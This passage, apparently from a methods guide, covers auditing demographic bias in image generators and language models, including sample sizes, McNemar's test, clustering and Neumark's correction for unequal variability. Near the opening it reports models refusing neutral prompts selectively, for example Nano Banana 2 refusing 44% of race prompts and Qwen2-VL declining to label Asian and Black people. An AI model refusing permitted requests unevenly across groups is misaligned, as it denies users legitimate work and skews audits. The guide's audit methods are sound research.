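Some requests produce no image. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21.2% of the neutral prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, including 44.0% of those about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned nothing for 0.3%. Nano Banana 2's average score is therefore based on an easier set of prompts. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) classify selective refusals as a form of bias.

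Refusals can also vary between runs. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked models to change the apparent race or sexual orientation of people in photographs and found that refusals were unpredictable and differed by group. Retrying until an image appears will erase that difference, so auditors should count the first response and record any retries separately.

The labeller may also refuse. In *VISTA* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen2-VL declined to answer questions about 50.8% of the Asian people and 35.4% of the Black people it was shown. If a generator drew equal numbers of both groups and Qwen2-VL refused to label them at those rates, Asian people would make up only 43% of the labelled images, which would look like a skew in the generator. Four of the other five models in *VISTA* refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

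Missing faces cause a similar problem, because a trigger that produces more silhouettes or distant figures leaves fewer people to label. Software settings can hide this problem. Gupta and Brown report that all 8,100 of their images had detectable faces, but they ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it return a label even when it finds no face.

Discarding images that the labeller marks "unclear" can hide a real skew. Suppose 100 requests without the trigger produce 50 women and 50 men. With the trigger, the generator draws 60 women and 40 men, but 20 of the women are in shadow and the labeller marks them "unclear". The split among the remaining people is still even, at 40 women and 40 men, so the audit finds no change.

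The auditor should therefore report women, men, unclear labels, missing faces and refusals as separate shares of all requests, and compare each share with and without the trigger. Unlabelled people also make the result uncertain. In this example, all 20 could be men or all 20 could be women, so the true share of women with the trigger lies between 40% and 60%. Until someone looks at those 20 images, the audit can't rule out a 10-point shift in either direction.

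## Matching outputs and choosing the sample size

An audit with too few outputs will usually miss a small skew, and the auditor may then mistake the failure to find one for evidence that none exists. The number of outputs needed depends mainly on the size of the skew, but also on whether the auditor compares outputs in pairs and how many different prompts the outputs come from.

### Matched and independent designs

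In a matched design, the auditor pairs each output from a prompt containing the trigger with an output from the same base prompt without the trigger, then compares the two. In an independent design, the auditor generates two separate sets of outputs and compares their overall rates.

Researchers who audit employers disagree about whether to use matching, which means sending at least two applications to the same employer. Matching removes some noise, because some employers call back nearly everyone and others nobody. But the applications may affect one another's chances.

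Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, looked for this effect in seven earlier experiments. Making one application stronger also raised the response rate for the other applications to the same job, by 31% as much as it raised the stronger application's own rate. One possible reason is that employers judge each applicant partly by the rest of the pool.

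In the 2004 résumé experiment, most employers received two résumés with White names and two with Black names. Each Black-named applicant therefore competed with two White-named applicants, while each White-named applicant competed with only one. If employers take White names as a sign of a stronger pool, this helps the Black-named applicants and makes the gap in callbacks look smaller than it is.

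Phillips estimates that correcting for this would raise measured racial discrimination by 19% on average. His estimate assumes that a detail affects other applicants in proportion to how it affects the applicant who has it, and he found signs that this isn't always true. In his simulations, the precision gained from matching was small compared with the bias it introduced. He recommends sending one application per job, or choosing each applicant's name independently of the others.

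This objection mostly doesn't apply to generators that keep no memory between requests, unless several applications share a prompt, as in a ranking, where moving one candidate up usually moves another down.

### When matching reduces noise

A discordant pair is a matched pair with different outcomes, such as a woman in one image and a man in the other. Matching reduces noise only if discordant pairs are rarer than they would be among unrelated outputs.

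Using the same base prompt can achieve this on its own. Suppose half the prompts ask for nurses and produce women 95% of the time, and the other half ask for mechanics and produce women 5% of the time. Two images from randomly chosen prompts differ in gender half the time, but two images from the same prompt do so only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If every prompt produced women 50% of the time, sharing a prompt would make no difference.

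Using the same random seed can make the pair even more alike. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, and the seed determines that noise, so two nearly identical prompts with the same seed often produce similar compositions. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) used one seed for the neutral, feminine and masculine versions of each prompt. *Strike a POSE* (2026), which compares pictures of men and women in 20 occupations, set aside 50 seeds per occupation for its final test, making 1,000 pairs per generator. It used other seeds to choose its settings, so the settings could not be tailored to the test seeds.

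Language models also use random numbers to choose each word. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out what happens when two models answer the same prompt with the same random numbers. For one-word answers, their result depends only on the two probabilities, so it also applies to one model answering two prompts.

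Suppose an application gets a yes from a model 50% of the time, and changing the name raises this to 53%. With separate random numbers, half of the pairs are discordant. Only the new name gets a yes in 26.5% of pairs, and only the old name does in 23.5%. With shared random numbers, 3% of pairs are discordant, and the new name gets the yes in all of them. The result with shared numbers requires a sampling method that never drops an answer because it has become more likely. PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses such a method by default.

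The saving is smaller in practice. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two models of different sizes on computer science questions, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed by 40%. The saving reached 75% for very similar models and fell to almost nothing for very different ones. They did not test pairs of prompts. If two prompts differ by one word and the answer is a single word, the saving should be large, as it is for similar models. In a long story, one early difference can change everything that follows, and the shared random numbers then no longer apply to the same choices.

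Many commercial services don't let users set a seed. Fixed seeds are also brittle, according to Wang (2025) in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, because they work only on exactly the same model. An auditor may therefore gain little by giving the audited model and the reference model the same seed.

Auditors can also remove random variation by making the model always give its most probable answer, as Gao and colleagues did in their hiring audit, but this changes what the audit measures. If a different name lowers the chance of a yes from 45% to 40%, the most probable answer is no both times, and the gap disappears. If it lowers the chance from 52% to 48%, the answer switches from yes to no, so a 4-point gap looks like a complete reversal. Unlike this method, fixing the seed or averaging many answers leaves the expected rate unchanged, as Wang points out.

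### McNemar's test

The standard test for matched yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs. If the trigger has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. If *b* pairs go one way and *c* go the other, the test statistic is:

*(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)*

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named one in 443. The statistic is 510² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. The other 22,628 pairs don't affect the statistic, but they affect the size of the gap, which is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

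With few discordant pairs, the auditor should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly. If nine of ten discordant pairs go the same way, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 2%. For an eight-to-two split it is about 11%, which is not significant.

The choice between the ordinary and exact versions of the McNemar test can decide whether a close result is significant. In an example from Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, two language models' scores on 10,042 questions differed by 0.46 points. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. An auditor should therefore choose the version in advance, along with the rest of the primary test. Kotawala also calculates that the benchmark had only about half the questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap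 of that size, so a result that only just reaches significance is weak evidence that an audit was large enough.

### How many outputs a 3-point shift needs

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3 percentage points at the 5% significance level. For an independent design, if *p* is the base rate, the number needed is roughly:

*outputs per group = 7.85 × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ shift²*

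The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At a base rate of 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,360 outputs per group and 8,720 in total.

For a matched design, the number depends on the share of pairs that are discordant:

*pairs = 7.85 × (discordant share − shift²) ÷ shift²*

If 20% of pairs are discordant, the auditor needs about 1,740 pairs, or 3,480 outputs, to detect a 3-point shift. The table shows how the required number of pairs changes with the discordant share for the same shift.

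| Discordant share | Pairs needed | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 | about 860 |
| 10% | about 860 | about 1,730 |
| 20% | about 1,740 | about 3,480 |
| 50% | about 4,350 | about 8,710 |

The last row shows the share to expect at a 50% base rate when matching has no effect. The total in that row is almost the same as for the independent design, so an auditor who can run both versions of each prompt loses almost no precision by matching, even if matching fails to reduce noise.

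Kotawala measured how much pairing reduces the required sample size in 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same benchmark questions. The formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 times. These comparisons tested whether answers were correct, so the reduction may differ for demographic outcomes.

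The discordant share is hard to guess, so the auditor should run a small pilot study, though its estimate won't be very precise either. If 40 of 200 pairs are discordant, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 26%, and the number of pairs needed could be anywhere from 1,300 to 2,270. Planning for the higher figure is safer. The auditor shouldn't use the effect seen in the pilot to choose the size of shift worth detecting, because a small pilot measures the effect very poorly.

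Auditors can also get the sample size wrong when using a power calculator. A common shortcut multiplies the calculator's sample size for independent groups by 1 minus the correlation between partners. Kotawala warns that this gives half the correct number if the calculator's figure allows for random variation in only one group. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut can give 515 pairs instead of the correct 1,028. Auditors can check a calculator by entering these rates. It should return about 1,470 outputs for each independent group, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the correct number of pairs.

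Labelling errors also increase the required sample size more in a matched design than in an independent one. If a labeller is 95% accurate for both women and men, an independent design needs about 23% more outputs because the measured shift shrinks. In a matched design, the shift shrinks too, and the errors also create false discordant pairs. If the errors on the two images are independent, a true discordant share of 20% becomes about 26%. The number of pairs needed then rises from 1,740 to about 2,760, an increase of almost 60%.

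### The cost of a reference model

The figures so far cover only the trigger effect in one model. Subtracting the effect in a reference model adds two more sets of outputs, each with its own random variation. In an independent design, this doubles the variance of the result, so each set has to be twice as large. With twice as many sets, the total number of outputs quadruples.

Testing whether two words interact requires a similar sample size, and testing that interaction against a reference model multiplies the required sample size again. These sample sizes are for detecting an effect of 3 percentage points in independent designs with rates near 50%.

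| Quantity tested | Sets of outputs | Outputs per set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger effect in one model | 2 | 4,360 | 8,720 |
| Excess effect over a reference model | 4 | 8,720 | 34,880 |
| Interaction of two words in one model | 4 | 8,720 | 34,880 |
| Interaction in excess of a reference model | 8 | 17,440 | 139,520 |

Matching also reduces the sample needed to detect the excess effect. With 20% discordant pairs in both models, this takes about 3,480 pairs per model, or 13,900 outputs in total instead of 34,880. If the reference model is cheap to run, generating many more outputs from it reduces the number needed from the audited model. As the reference sample grows, its random variation becomes negligible, and the number needed from the audited model falls back towards 4,360 per set. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley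 and colleagues, 2025) extends power and sample-size calculations to audits that vary several traits at once.

Large shifts can be detected with far smaller samples. The smallest excess effect that Naseh and colleagues reported for their six altered models was 25 points, which needs only about 125 images in each of four sets. Their 300 prompts per cell were more than enough to detect effects of that size, but too few for small interactions. Measuring the interaction between "professor" and "cinematic" in excess of the unaltered model means comparing eight cells. At the rates they reported, most of them far from 50%, 300 prompts per cell with one image each give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 17 points. The estimated interaction was much smaller, at −7 points.

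### The smallest effect an audit can detect

A budget or dataset often fixes the number of outputs, so the auditor needs to know what the audit could detect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true shift that an audit of a given size will find with a stated probability, usually 80%.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models decide on job, loan and university applications. They changed one feature of each application, such as the applicant's apparent gender or religion, and applied McNemar's test to between 766 and 2,500 pairs per feature. They calculated the following minimum detectable effects, in percentage points, assuming 20% of pairs are discordant.

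| Pairs | 5% level | 1% level | 0.5% level | 0.1% level | 0.05% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 800 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many pairs. The stricter levels matter because an auditor who tests many features needs stronger evidence for each one. Arcuschin and colleagues' thresholds ranged from about 0.03% to 0.16%.

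The table's figures are too high for many of their tests. They observed discordant shares of 5% to 20%, and at 5% every figure would be about half as large. They attribute their detection of some effects of only 1.5 to 2.2 points to larger samples and less strict thresholds, but the low discordant shares probably helped too.

Their confidence intervals seem to contradict their tests. They report 52 significant effects, but the 95% intervals for 17 of them include zero. For example, Gemma 3 12B favoured applicants with African-American names by 3.3 points in the hiring task, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.8 points. A reader who saw only the interval would conclude that the effect could easily be due to chance.

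The contradiction arises because they calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two sets of decisions as independent samples, whereas McNemar's test uses the pairs. The independent calculation includes the large differences between strong and weak applications, which cancel out within a pair. For the Gemma effect to pass even the loosest of their usual thresholds, its paired standard error can't have been much more than 1 point. A paired interval would therefore be no wider than about 1.2 to 5.4 points and would exclude zero.

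In another of their results, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for minority applicants 6 percentage points more often across 1,490 pairs, with a reported interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points. The p-value implies that about 10% of the pairs were discordant, which gives a paired interval of about 4.4 to 7.6 points, about half as wide. Arcuschin and colleagues present the 35 intervals that exclude zero as confirmation of those effects. Because the intervals ignore the pairing, the fact that the other 17 include zero is not enough reason to doubt those effects.

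### Repeated outputs are not new prompts

The sample sizes above assume that every pair provides separate information. This isn't true when an auditor generates many pairs from each prompt, because the trigger may have an unusually large or small effect in a particular scene, which all pairs from that scene share.

Wang separates noise due to the choice of prompts from noise due to variation among outputs for the same prompt. Generating more outputs per prompt reduces only the second. Balestri, for instance, generated 400 images for each of four neutral phrases, enough to measure the models' response to each phrase quite precisely. But the results can't show how the models respond to neutral phrases in general, because the sample contains only four phrases.

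Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering increases the required sample:

*design effect = 1 + (outputs per prompt − 1) × intraclass correlation*

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts. In a matched design, the formula counts pairs instead of single outputs, and the differences between prompts are differences in the trigger's effect. If 20% of pairs are discordant, a correlation of 0.05 means the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that correlation, the 1,740 pairs needed to detect a 3-point shift become the following numbers:

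| Pairs per prompt | Design effect | Prompts needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,740 | 1,740 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 418 | 2,090 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 170 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 104 | 10,400 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting this shift, the auditor needs at least 87 prompts (1,740 × 0.05), however many images each prompt is used to generate. An audit with 50 prompts would have too few even with a million images per prompt.

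Repeated outputs are still useful when most of the noise comes from generation. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. If two typical models each answer every problem once, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired analysis, or 8 points in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang found that random variation between answers usually exceeded the variation between questions, but studied only tests of correctness. If new prompts are easy to write, one pair per prompt is still the most efficient choice.

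The analysis must also account for the clustering. McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, so an auditor with several pairs per prompt should first average the differences within each prompt, then test whether those averages differ from zero. Alternatively, the auditor can resample whole prompts, with all their outputs, to estimate the margin of error.

Ignoring clusters can change conclusions. Kotawala looked at the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The benchmark was too small to detect four of the gaps reliably when he treated the questions as independent, and six when he treated questions from the same subject as a cluster.

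A strong result can remain significant after the correction. Gao and colleagues averaged four pairs per job posting. In the worst case, pairs from the same posting would always agree, so four would provide no more information than one. The statistic of 186 would then fall to about 47, which is still far above 3.84.

### An audit of accelerated image models

When an auditor measures a change in a single share, such as the share of women, chance can push the result up or down, so its effects cancel out over many prompts. An auditor who compares many categories at once often uses a distance, which can't be negative. Even two identical models will seem to differ on this measure, because random variation adds to the distance rather than cancelling out.

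*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 accelerated image models with their originals to see whether speeding them up had changed details that the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of a car. An accelerated model may produce an image in one to four steps, where the original takes about 30. The main audit measured colour, background, lighting and viewpoint, not demographics.

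The study combined 48 everyday objects with four prompt templates, such as "a photo of a {object}", to make 192 prompts. Each model generated 64 images per prompt, with the same seeds for both models where possible. A vision-language model then assigned each image one of 11 colours or marked it "unclear".

The comparison for each prompt used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' colour shares. A distance of 0.2 means that 20% of one model's images would have to change colour for the shares to match. In simulations with 64 images per model, two identical sources had an average distance of 0.197. A test based on this raw distance had a false positive rate of 98%.

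Yin and colleagues tried to correct this by estimating how far apart two random samples from the reference model would be and subtracting that figure. The average error fell to 0.008, but the false-alarm rate was still 56%. They used the corrected distance to rank models by the size of their shift. It is good enough for that, but not for deciding whether a shift exists.

For that decision they used cross-fitting, which splits the images into two halves. In the first half, the accelerated model might draw more red cars and fewer grey ones. The auditor then measures how strongly the same pattern appears in the second half, swaps the halves and averages the two results. If the pattern in the first half was only chance, the second half is as likely to show the opposite pattern as the same one, so the result averages about zero. False alarms fell to 5.2%, close to the intended 5%.

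The number of images per prompt greatly affected what this test could detect. These are the simulation results for a true distance of 0.15.

| Images per prompt from each model | False alarms | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.4% | 31.2% |
| 16 | 7.1% | 51.8% |
| 32 | 5.8% | 74.6% |
| 64 | 5.2% | 92.1% |
| 96 | 5.0% | 96.8% |

The corrected colour distances ranged from 0.054 for the LCM model to 0.303 for a four-step version of NitroFusion. LCM's raw distance was 0.204, so about three quarters of it was noise. Two accelerated models, DMD2 and Turbo, produced less grey and more warm colours than their reference, while a fast version of the FLUX model produced more grey and fewer warm colours.

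When the prompt named a colour, the colour shift shrank by 74% to 90% in the five accelerated models tested. Prompts that specify a detail would therefore have hidden most of the change, as they would have hidden OpenAI's adjustment to DALL·E 2. Changes in common measures of image quality and diversity each explained less than 5% of the variation in colour shift from object to object.

Yin and colleagues also allowed for clustering by resampling whole objects, because prompts about the same object tended to shift together. The intraclass correlation was 0.184 for objects and 0.029 for templates. With four prompts per object, the object correlation gives a design effect of about 1.55, so the 192 prompts provided about as much information as 124 unrelated ones. Adding objects would have been more useful than adding prompts for the same objects.

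A small supplementary test covered perceived gender and skin tone, using 32 occupation prompts with 64 seeds each. Turbo increased gender bias relative to its reference by 0.070 on the study's scale (95% interval 0.035 to 0.113). Two other accelerated models showed no clear change, and a fourth slightly reduced the bias.

For skin tone, the shift was 0.111 for Turbo, 0.038 for LCM and 0.016 for a model called Lightning. The intervals for Turbo and LCM excluded zero, but these figures use the corrected distance, which gave false alarms in 56% of the colour simulations. LCM's interval began at just 0.008, so its shift could well be noise. Turbo's is more credible because its interval began at 0.072, but the cross-fitted test would be a better check.

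## When unequal variability looks like discrimination

A large sample can show that a model passes two groups at different rates, but not that the model prefers one of them. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that an audit can find such a gap even when the evaluator has no preference. Heckman (1998) points out in *Detecting Discrimination* that an audit can also hide real discrimination. The objection applies to any yes-or-no outcome, such as a model's decision to shortlist a candidate, approve a loan or refuse a request.

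### Equal averages, unequal spreads

Heckman and Siegelman model an employer as interviewing applicants whose hidden score exceeds a threshold. Part of the score comes from what the application states, and the rest comes from what the employer has to guess, such as the applicant's reliability. An audit makes the stated part identical for both groups. Even if employers think the groups are equally reliable on average, they may think that reliability varies more in one of them.

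In the following example, both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same average. The spread, or standard deviation, is 1 unit for group A and 1.25 units for group B.

| Average score | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below the bar | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit above the bar | 84.1% | 78.8% |

A weak application passes only if the guessed part of its score is unusually high, and a strong one fails only if that part is unusually low. Both happen more often in group B, the more variable group. The same evaluator therefore seems to favour group B when the auditor sends weak applications and group A when the auditor sends strong ones.

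The ratio of the two spreads limits how large a false gap can be. The table gives the largest false gap possible at each ratio, whatever the threshold.

| Ratio of spreads | Largest false gap |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.3 points |
| 1.25 | 5.4 points |
| 1.5 | 9.7 points |
| 2 | 16.1 points |

Neumark simulated an audit of employers with no racial preference, using a spread ratio of 1.5, and found false effects of about 10 points in either direction.

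An auditor can also calculate what difference in spread would explain a particular gap. In the 2004 résumé experiment, the callback rates of 9.65% and 6.45% imply that the average White-named applicant was 1.30 standard deviations below the bar for a callback and the average Black-named applicant was 1.52 below it. If employers had no preference, White-named applicants' scores would have to vary about 17% more than Black-named applicants' scores to produce this gap. A difference of that size is quite possible, so the gap alone can't rule out unequal variability as the explanation.

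### Neumark's correction

Neumark solves this by varying the quality of the applications. Suppose group B again has a spread of 1.25, but the evaluator also takes 0.25 units off every group B score. The auditor sends weak applications, which put group A one unit below the bar on average, and strong ones, which put it one unit above.

| | Weak applications | Strong applications |
|---|---|---|
| Group A passes | 15.9% | 84.1% |
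| Group B passes | 15.9% | 72.6% |

An audit that used only the weak applications would find no gap and miss the penalty. With both levels, the auditor can recover it in three steps:

1. Convert each pass rate into a distance from the bar, measured in that group's own spread. Group A is at −1 and +1, and group B is at −1 and +0.6.
2. Compare how far the better qualifications move each group. Group A moves 2 units and group B moves 1.6. If the qualifications are worth the same for both groups, group B's spread must be 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 times as large.
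3. Multiply group B's distances by 1.25 to put both groups on the same scale. Group B is then at −1.25 and +0.75, which is 0.25 below group A at both levels.

On real data, Neumark does all this at once with a heteroskedastic probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the spread differ between groups. The model can be hard to fit. *The Plateau Problem in the Heteroskedastic Probit Model* (Weickert, 2015) found that the usual algorithms often fail on it, and Neumark had computational problems with some of his estimates for men.

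Neumark could apply the correction to the 2004 experiment because it used résumés of two quality levels. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Employers may reward skills less when the applicant is Black, but Neumark points out that a larger spread for Black applicants would produce the same pattern.

He estimated that the spread for Black-named applicants was 1.15 to 1.37 times as large, depending on the applicants and controls included, although none of these ratios differed significantly from 1. Because callbacks were rare, a larger spread would have helped Black applicants and made discrimination look smaller than it was. Correcting for this increased the estimated racial penalty from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. The corrected estimates are much less precise, with standard errors of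 about 4 points, compared with less than 1 for the original gap.

### When qualifications count differently

The correction assumes that at least some qualifications add the same amount to the hidden score in both groups. This assumption can fail if Black applicants attended worse schools on average, because employers may then infer less from an extra year of their schooling. It can also fail if employers discriminate specifically against highly educated Black applicants.

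An auditor who varies several qualifications can partly test the assumption. If only the spread differs, the measured effect of every qualification should be weaker for one group by the same factor. In Neumark's main analyses of the 2004 data, the differences between these factors were small enough to be due to chance.

Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption. If an employer gave every qualification of a Black applicant 80% of its normal weight, the results would show the same pattern as if the spread were 1.25 times as large, and the correction would count that discount as a difference in spread. Neumark thinks this is unlikely when there are many qualifications, but an employer who distrusts a group's credentials might well discount all of them about equally.

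Neumark also simulated what happens when the assumption is wrong. Even when a qualification counted twice as much for White applicants, the correction did not falsely indicate discrimination, though it overstated discrimination that was present. He warns that this result is less clear-cut when the bar differs from the average of the guessed part of the score, as it usually will.

### Ten experiments reanalysed

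Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten experiments that had varied the quality of applications. The six labour-market experiments gave 13 estimates, all of which originally showed significant discrimination. In the table, a negative gap means the minority got fewer callbacks, and the last column is the minority's spread divided by the majority's.

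| Group | Original gap (points) | Corrected gap (standard error) | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish names, Belgium, callback | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Turkish names, Belgium, immediate interview | −5.6 | +7.3 (8.7) | 0.55 |
| Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Lesbians, Cyprus | −41.1 | −49.9 (1.6) | 2.27 |
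| Malays compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Chinese names, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Indian names, Canada | −5.6 | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| English first name and Chinese surname, Canada | −6.3 | −2.9 (5.4) | 0.84 |
| Pakistani names, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Greek names, Canada | −3.5 | −16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| British names, Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
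| Black names, United States | −3.0 | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

After the correction, six of the 13 still showed discrimination, including the American estimate, which was significant only at the 10% level. Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence of discrimination in hiring is less robust than it seems.

That conclusion is fair, but the count of six makes the evidence look weaker than it is. The estimate for Pakistani names hardly changed, but it stopped being significant because its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The estimated gap for Greek names grew, but became too imprecise to be informative. Neumark and Rich acknowledge that the more flexible model gives up precision to remove bias.

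The Malaysian result is hard to believe. A ratio of 0.11 means that employers' guesses about Chinese applicants varied nine times as much as their guesses about Malays. It seems more likely that the qualifications counted differently for the two groups, although the data easily passed the test of the assumption that they counted equally.

The housing results held up much better. All seven estimates from the four experiments remained significant, with corrected gaps of 7 to 18 points against Arab, Moroccan and Black applicants. Neumark and Rich suggest that a rental enquiry can include most of what a landlord cares about, mainly ability to pay, so little is left to guess. The results probably also held up because majority applicants got a positive reply to 39% to 59% of enquiries, close to the 50% at which spread makes no difference.

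### Where a generator's spread comes from

Neumark designed the correction for employers, so applying it to generators is an extrapolation. The main difference is where the variation comes from. In theory, employers who receive the same application should all make the same decision, so Neumark has to assume that firms differ or that employers make random errors to explain why their decisions vary. With a generator, an auditor can observe much of the variation directly.

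Some of the variability in a model's answers comes from random sampling. In a one-word answer, sampling adds the same amount of randomness whichever group the prompt mentions, because the amount depends only on the model's settings, so it can't make the answers for one group more variable. If the model writes out its reasoning first, sampling also affects the reasoning, and that effect could differ between groups.

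Sampling may matter little in practice. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to score 172,800 pairings of a freelancer's profile with a client's project, three times each. Only 2.48% of the pairings received different scores, and none changed by more than 1 point on a 10-point scale.

The rest of the spread comes from the mix of prompts. A name may raise the score on one application and lower it on another. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes and tribes and found no significant difference from other surnames overall. But individual résumés showed gaps. The model GPT-OSS-120B gave an IT résumé 85 out of 100 under both Pooja Nadar, a protected-group name, and Pooja Duraisamy. After two qualifications were removed, it scored the résumé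 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. For a different job and model, the gap favoured the protected-group name.

Roy and colleagues picked these examples because they were extreme, so they don't show which group's scores vary more. But if such swings were more common for one group's names, pass rates could differ even with equal average scores.

Models seem to treat some groups more uniformly than others. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this homogeneity bias and cites research in which language models described subordinate racial groups more uniformly than dominant ones. The research concerned descriptions of people, so it is only indirect evidence about the spread of scores.

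### Testing several quality levels

An auditor needs applications of different quality to distinguish unequal variability from preference. Roy and colleagues built a suitable set for another purpose. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, then made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones.

Their results also show how this approach can fail. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0, the version without three required qualifications 59.5, and the version with three extra qualifications 81.2. But the model shortlisted every version every time, so its yes-or-no answers contained no information about spread or preference. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports the same problem in another résumé audit, in which most models shortlisted all candidates. To avoid this,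 a pilot study can find levels of résumé quality at which the model shortlists some applications and rejects others.

The most useful level is the one at which group A passes half the time. If scores are symmetric, group A's average score is then at the bar, and a group B with the same average would also pass half the time, however spread out its scores were. If group B passes less than half the time, the model gives it lower scores on average. The auditor doesn't need to assume that qualifications count equally for both groups, but the result applies only to applications of that quality.

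The same reasoning makes Vohra and Ravikiran's null result more convincing. Their models passed 56% of applications in hiring and lending and 36% in triage. At those rates, a spread ratio of 1.25 could create or hide a gap of only about 1 percentage point in hiring and lending and 3 percentage points in triage.

### Reading scores instead of decisions

An auditor who can get numeric scores can compare the groups' averages and spreads directly, without estimating either from pass rates, but the scores must be fine-grained enough to show a difference. In *Beyond the Name*, models gave candidates such similar scores that any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

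Telling the model to use the full scale may help, but could also exaggerate differences. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested this with 4,100 résumés and four models. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups averaged 0.067 on a normalised scale with the instruction "Use the full range and be precise", and 0.064 without it. The paper concludes that the wording affects the spread of scores but not the order of the groups. This roughly holds for the top and bottom groups, but for some models the group averages under different wordings correlated at only about 0.6.

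Scores also don't always predict decisions. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's shortlisted résumés from its rejected ones, and found cut-offs of 53 to 73 in four models. Nemotron-3-Ultra's cut-off reproduced its decisions with 98.7% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to shortlisted and rejected résumés. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reached only 78.4%, so a single cut-off describes that model's decisions less well. An auditor should therefore collect both scores and decisions.

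Some models can report the probability of each possible next word, which gives a score tied directly to the decision. The auditor can convert the probability of "yes" into log-odds, which are zero when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it answers "yes" whenever the log-odds are above zero. Suppose the log-odds average −1 for both groups, with spreads of 1 and 1.25. The rates of "yes" answers would differ by 5 points, as in the first example, but the auditor could see from the log-odds that the averages are equal.

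Auditors can also use numeric scores to test the assumption behind Neumark's correction, that qualifications count equally for every group, because a larger spread doesn't change how many points a qualification adds on average. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, the average differences between demographic groups were minimal, but qualifications counted more for some groups than for others. The correction could therefore have misled an auditor who applied it to yes-or-no decisions from that model.

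### Harm and preference are different questions

One could reply to Heckman and Siegelman that a lower pass rate harms people whatever its cause. The 80% rule, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases, also compares outcomes regardless of cause. As *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes it, a ratio between two groups' selection rates below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But whether an evaluator passes can depend on which applications the auditor sends. In the first example, the ratio is 0.75 for weak applications, which fails the rule, and 0.94 for strong ones, which passes.

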